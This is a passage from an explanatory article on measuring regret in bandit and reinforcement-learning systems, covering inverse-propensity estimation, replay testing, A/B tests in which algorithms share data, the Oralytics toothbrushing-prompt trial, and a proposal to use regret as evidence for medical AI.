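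Baek and Farias propose maximising the product of the groups' gains. In this example, the second group would make 65 of the trials. The first group's regret would fall from 56 to 49.5 and the second's from 26 to 13. Total regret would be 62.5 instead of 56. In a case study using data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, they also found that a fairer division between racial and age groups raised total regret only slightly.

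### Is the fault in the reward or in the sum?

Adding up the right reward would have worked for the shop that counted clicks. If it could measure profit per visitor, regret in profit would rank its policies correctly. But many aims, such as giving a troubled user good advice, have no direct measurement that a system could learn from. For these aims, even a better reward is still a proxy, and low regret can't show whether it is a good one.

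The reply is only partly right about delay. A designer can wait for the later outcome and extend the horizon, but any total that stops at a fixed date still omits what happens afterwards.

It is weakest when the concern is who bears the losses. A designer could add up the logarithm of each person's expected reward, since maximising this sum also maximises the geometric mean, but the system doesn't observe expected rewards. In the trial, it observes only whether each patient recovers. Whatever values the designer gives to recovery and failure, the expected total depends only on the expected number of recoveries. That number is 7,500 in every row of the table, so no choice of values can give the even distribution a higher expected total.

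The same difficulty arises if a loss matters more when it falls on a group that has already lost a lot, because how much it matters then depends on earlier rounds. The designer could include each group's past losses in the state of an MDP, or give a single reward at the end that depends on everyone's results. In the second case the sum has only one term, and the designer has already made every judgement about fairness in defining it.

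## How can regret and reward be measured in a system already in use?

An operator can add up the rewards in a live system's log, but the log does not include the rewards the benchmark would have produced. The operator therefore has to estimate regret from incomplete data or use a different measure, and each option depends on its own assumptions.

### The highest observed average

The simplest substitute for the best arm's mean is the highest average reward in the log. Multiplying it by the number of rounds and subtracting the total reward gives an estimate of regret. The estimate is fairly accurate if one arm is clearly better than the others and the system has tried every arm often. Suppose a shop shows 560 visitors a message with a sales rate of 50 per cent, and shows 99,440 visitors a message with a rate of 60 per cent. The pseudo-regret is 56, and the estimate is typically within about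 12 of that.

If the arms are nearly equal, the estimate of regret is too high. Suppose ten messages each lead 50 per cent of visitors to buy, and the shop shows each message to 1,000 people. Regret is zero because every message is equally good. But by chance, the best-performing message will have a sales rate of about 52.4 per cent, which gives an estimated regret of about 243 sales.

The estimate is far too low if the system has wrongly dropped the best arm. Suppose a greedy system shows the 60 per cent message once, makes no sale and shows the 50 per cent message to the other 9,999 visitors. The pseudo-regret is about 1,000 sales. The highest average in the log is about 50 per cent, so the estimated regret is less than one sale. Adaptive sampling also tends to make averages too low in less extreme cases, as described earlier.

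### A held-out group

A company can keep a random group of users on a fixed policy, such as the message it used before. The difference in average reward between this group and the users served by the system shows how much the system gains over the fixed policy. Both groups experience the same holidays and price changes, so the comparison remains fair when demand shifts, as long as neither group affects the other.

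Comparison with a held-out group measures the system's gain over the old message, whereas regret is its shortfall from the best message. Suppose the old message sells to 50 per cent of the held-out group and the system sells to 57 per cent of its own 10,000 visitors, a gain of 700 sales. If the best message would sell to 60 per cent, the system's regret is 300 sales, but if some neglected message would sell to 70 per cent, its regret is 1,300. The measured gain is 700 in both cases, so regret cannot be calculated from it alone.

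### Reweighting the log

Fiez and colleagues compared two messages by dividing each one's sales by its propensity, the probability with which the system showed it. This method, called inverse-propensity estimation, can also estimate what another policy would have earned, even one that treats different visitors differently. For another policy, π, the formula is

estimated total reward = Σₜ rₜ × π(aₜ) / pₜ.

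Here aₜ and rₜ are the logged action and reward, pₜ is the system's probability of choosing that action, and π(aₜ) is the other policy's probability of choosing it in the same situation.

Suppose a shop has this log:

| Visitors | Message | Probability | Times shown | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | A | 0.8 | 800 | 80 |
| New | B | 0.2 | 200 | 10 |
| Returning | A | 0.9 | 900 | 90 |
| Returning | B | 0.1 | 100 | 20 |

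The system made 200 sales. A policy of showing A to new visitors and B to returning ones would have made an estimated

80/0.8 + 20/0.1 = 300 sales.

The system's estimated regret against this policy is therefore 100. The figure of 300 has a standard error of about 46. If the system had shown B to returning visitors with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, the standard error would be about 142, because the estimate would depend on about ten visitors. If the shop estimates the results of many policies and uses the highest estimate as its benchmark, luck will again tend to make the benchmark too high.

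The method fails if the system gives an action no chance of being chosen. If it never showed B to returning visitors, the formula would leave those visitors out and estimate only 100 sales. Each of the 1,000 returning visitors could have bought once or not at all, so the true figure could be anywhere from 100 to 1,100. More data from the same system would not narrow this range.

An operator can avoid the problem by giving every action a fixed minimum probability, but regret then grows linearly. The formula also assumes that each action affects only its own round, so it would give the news site whose sensational content drove readers away later a misleading estimate.

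### Replaying random traffic

Replay is a way to test how an algorithm would learn, using a log in which an earlier system chose every action at random with equal probability. For each visitor in the log, the algorithm picks a message. If the earlier system showed the visitor that message, the algorithm receives the recorded reward and updates its estimates. Otherwise the tester skips the record. Lihong Li and co-workers used replay in 2010 to test news recommendation methods at Yahoo, and published a fuller analysis in 2011.

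With ten messages, about one record in ten matches, so a log of a million visitors provides a test of about 100,000 rounds. These rounds resemble a live run if the population of visitors does not change and earlier messages do not affect later visitors. The tester can also estimate the best message's mean reward, because the log contains a large random sample for every message. But collecting the log requires choosing messages at random, which has linear regret.

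### When two algorithms learn from the same data

Companies often choose between two learning algorithms with an A/B test, in which each algorithm serves a random group of users. But in many recommendation systems, both algorithms learn from both groups. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which one group received more new content. Users in the other group also began to consume more of it, although nobody had changed the algorithm that served them.

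Li, Wang and Wang ask when such a test picks the wrong algorithm. In their model, two users arrive in each round, one for each algorithm, and both rewards go into a shared history. They compare the difference between the two algorithms' expected regret in this test with the difference if each algorithm had served all the users alone.

When two algorithms share data in a test, the worse one wins if it explores too little. Suppose a company shows each of a million visitors one of two messages, which lead to sales 60 and 50 per cent of the time. On average, a greedy policy run alone loses about 20,000 sales because it sometimes gets stuck on the weaker message, while UCB1 loses at most about 1,100. In a shared test, UCB1 keeps trying both messages, and the greedy policy learns from the results without losing sales on the trials itself. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy policy's expected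 regret then stays below a constant however long the test runs, while UCB1's still grows at least as fast as log T. The greedy policy wins the test, but if the company then gives it all the traffic, it can no longer learn from UCB1's exploration.

On average, the test identifies the better algorithm if the worse one explores too much. Li and colleagues prove this for versions of UCB and of a greedy policy with random exploration, in which a parameter sets the amount of exploration. An algorithm that explores more than necessary lowers its own users' rewards, whether or not it shares the results.

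A company could avoid the problem by separating the two groups' data, but each algorithm would then learn more slowly, and the company would have to maintain two sets of data and models. It could instead give all users one algorithm for a while and then the other. But demand might change between the two periods, and a recommendation from the first might lead to a purchase in the second.

Li and colleagues suggest a check for companies that increase a new algorithm's share of traffic in stages. If giving more users to the apparent winner lowers the average reward over all users, the winner may depend on the other algorithm's exploration. When a greedy policy is tested against UCB, total regret must rise at some point as the greedy policy's share grows, because regret is low when UCB serves everyone and linear when the greedy policy does. However, this argument does not show where the rise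 begins. Even a small share of traffic may let UCB explore enough for both, so a company that stops at an even split could miss the warning. A seasonal fall in demand could cause a false alarm.

### The Oralytics trial

The Oralytics trial shows that researchers need much more than a reward total to judge a learning system in use. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report on a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. From September 2023 to July 2024, the trial enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles, about five every two weeks. Each received an electric toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days.

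Twice a day, an hour before the participant's usual brushing time, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt. It made 140 decisions per person. The algorithm was a form of Thompson sampling that based its decisions on the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the participant had opened the app the day before. It updated its estimates every Sunday. Because 140 decisions provide little evidence about one person, it learned a single model from everyone's data.

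The reward was a measure of brushing quality, in seconds, minus a cost for sending a prompt. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the cost represents the harm a prompt does to the effect of later prompts. The cost applied only if the person had recently received many prompts, and part of it applied only if they were also brushing well. The total reward was therefore not the same as total brushing quality. The trial's registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, gives the primary aim as finding out whether sending a prompt improves brushing compared with not sending one, which concerns neither total.

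To help answer that question, the researchers kept the probability of sending a prompt within fixed limits, away from 0 and 1, and recorded it for every decision. These recorded probabilities are also the propensities that the reweighting formula needs.

### Faults, fallbacks and monitoring

The trial's designers expected faults and fixed the responses in advance, because improvised changes would have made it unclear what treatment the participants had received. Each morning the system prepared a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, not just for that day. If a phone could not obtain a new schedule, it used the last one. If the system could not calculate a schedule, it chose each prompt with probability 0.5. If data were missing or malformed, the algorithm left them out of its updates. Trella and colleagues list these faults in the algorithm's service:

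| Fault | Days | Participants affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service went down | 16–17 November 2023 | 23 | Phones used the last schedule |
| Service went down | 24–25 January 2024 | 24 | Phones used the last schedule |
| Failure to read the database | Three separate days | 1, 1 and 5 | Random prompts |
| Missing data on app use | Eight days in November and December | 1 each day | Data left out of updates |

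An automatic monitor emailed the engineers about serious faults. In one case, the growing number of participants had pushed the system over its limit on data requests, so data on app use came back empty. The engineers fixed this by making the requests more efficient.

The clinical staff found another fault themselves when their dashboard showed that only a small fraction of participants had prompts scheduled. The algorithm's service was working, but the program that passed schedules to the phones had not waited long enough for the service to respond and had sent some participants blank schedules. The engineers fixed the program on the next business day and recorded which decisions the fault had affected. Without that record, an analyst could mistake a prompt that never arrived for one that had no effect. As of spring 2024, Trella and colleagues had found no fault caused by the algorithm that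 seriously compromised participants' experience or the data's scientific value.

However, an engineering fault elsewhere had saved seven participants' data incorrectly, which left 72 participants for the later analysis. Other data never reached the researchers. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) report in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* that the toothbrushes had no storage, so a failed connection could lose a brushing session permanently.

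Related trials had faults that would also affect reward estimates. HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, sometimes had to make decisions before the latest step counts arrived, so it used estimated counts. The real counts later overwrote the estimates, and researchers could no longer reconstruct how the algorithm had made those decisions. In a trial of MiWaves, an app for reducing cannabis use, a bug made the algorithm use the wrong time of day. The researchers fixed the bug during the trial and gave the corrected program a new version number, so they could match each decision to the code that made it.

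Total brushing quality would have shown very little of this. The 72 participants averaged about 69 seconds per decision, or roughly 695,000 seconds in all. The two service outages affected at most 188 decisions, so losing ten seconds of brushing on each would have lowered the total by less than 0.3 per cent. But leaving out seven of the 79 participants would lower the total by about 9 per cent, even though nobody had brushed any less.

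### Did the algorithm learn?

A reward total also would not have shown whether the algorithm learned when to send prompts. During the trial, its estimate of the prompts' benefit rose from week to week in some situations, which could have come from learning or from chance. To check, Trella and colleagues built a simulation of the 72 participants and reran the trial 500 times for each of 16 situations, with the simulated prompts having no effect in that situation. If the reruns produced trends like the real one, chance could explain it.

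The real trend differed clearly from the simulated ones on evenings when a participant had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. This suggests that the algorithm had learned that prompts helped in that situation. It also seems to have learned not to send prompts on mornings when a participant was already brushing well and using the app. But on mornings when a participant had been brushing poorly, had received several recent prompts and had not used the app, a trend that looked promising was probably due to chance.

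This analysis tests whether the algorithm learned something about prompts, but it does not measure regret or show that participants brushed better than they would have under a fixed schedule. It also relies on a model of each person fitted to only 140 decisions. The model assumes that a prompt can never make someone brush less, so the simulation could not represent people who brushed less because the prompts annoyed them.

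The researchers used the same simulation to compare two algorithms, one that learned from everyone's data and one that learned from each person's data separately. The first averaged 69.7 seconds of brushing per decision and the second 69.4. The difference is larger than simulation noise would explain, but over a 70-day trial it adds up to only about 49 seconds per person.

Trella and colleagues planned a second phase, a randomised trial, for spring 2025. That trial now appears to be listed under a different name. Tundra Space, a site that lists clinical trials, gives a planned enrolment of 230 people from January 2026 and a planned finish in September 2027. No results were available as of October 2026. According to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, both groups receive ordinary instruction and feedback on their brushing for 19 weeks,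 and one also receives personalised coaching through Oralytics.

The comparison will show the gain from the coaching as a whole, not the algorithm's regret. If the coached group brushes better, it could be because the messages work at any time of day. To measure the benefit of learning, the trial would need a third group that gets the same messages on a fixed or random schedule.

### Regret as clinical evidence

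*Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes that hospitals and regulators use cumulative regret as part of the evidence on medical AI systems that keep learning after release. They would also track how a system's uncertainty changes, whether its predicted probabilities remain accurate and how severe its worst errors are. Regulators could require a system to keep its regret within a set limit. These measures would supplement randomised trials.

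Chakraborty gives the example of a system that advises whether to treat a slow-growing cancer or watch it. Its advice might be right on average but repeatedly delay treatment for patients whose cancer then progresses. A measure of accuracy at each decision could miss the harm from these delays, whereas regret would add it up.

The proposal defines regret as the loss from each action taken minus that of the action that would have been best in hindsight. A serious difficulty is that each patient's best action depends on an outcome nobody observes. Suppose two treatments each cure half of patients, and no test can predict who will respond to which. If responses to the two are independent, at least one treatment would work for 75 per cent of patients. Among 10,000 patients, choosing in hindsight would cure about 7,500 and any real policy about 5,000, so regret is about 2,500 even though no doctor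 could have done better.

Regret is zero if both treatments work for exactly the same patients, and 5,000 if each works only where the other fails. Even a perfect randomised trial could not show which figure is right, because each patient receives only one treatment.

A more practical measure would compare the system's average results with those of a specific policy, such as the current treatment guideline. Hospitals would need to follow patients for long enough to see the outcome and agree on how to weigh different harms. Every treatment the guideline might recommend would need some chance of being chosen, and hospitals would need to record the probability of each treatment. If doctors make the final choice, analysts must estimate these probabilities from medical records. Their estimates can be biased if doctors respond to symptoms that the records leave out.

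Precision would also be a problem. Suppose the guideline recommends one treatment for 1,000 similar patients, but only 50, chosen at random, receive it, and 80 per cent of those 50 recover. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the recovery rate extends about 11 percentage points either side. The number of recoveries expected if all 1,000 patients had received the treatment is therefore uncertain by about 111 in either direction, so a regulator could not check whether the system had kept its regret below 50.

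Chakraborty acknowledges that clinical outcomes are often rare or missing and that ethics limits how much a system may explore. The paper's numerical example simulates a year in which a system's predictions become less accurate and its worst errors grow, but it does not calculate regret. Oralytics recorded its probabilities of sending a toothbrushing reminder and kept them away from 0 and 1, which meets one of the main requirements for estimating regret against a fixed policy. However, randomizing reminders is much easier to justify than randomizing cancer treatments.
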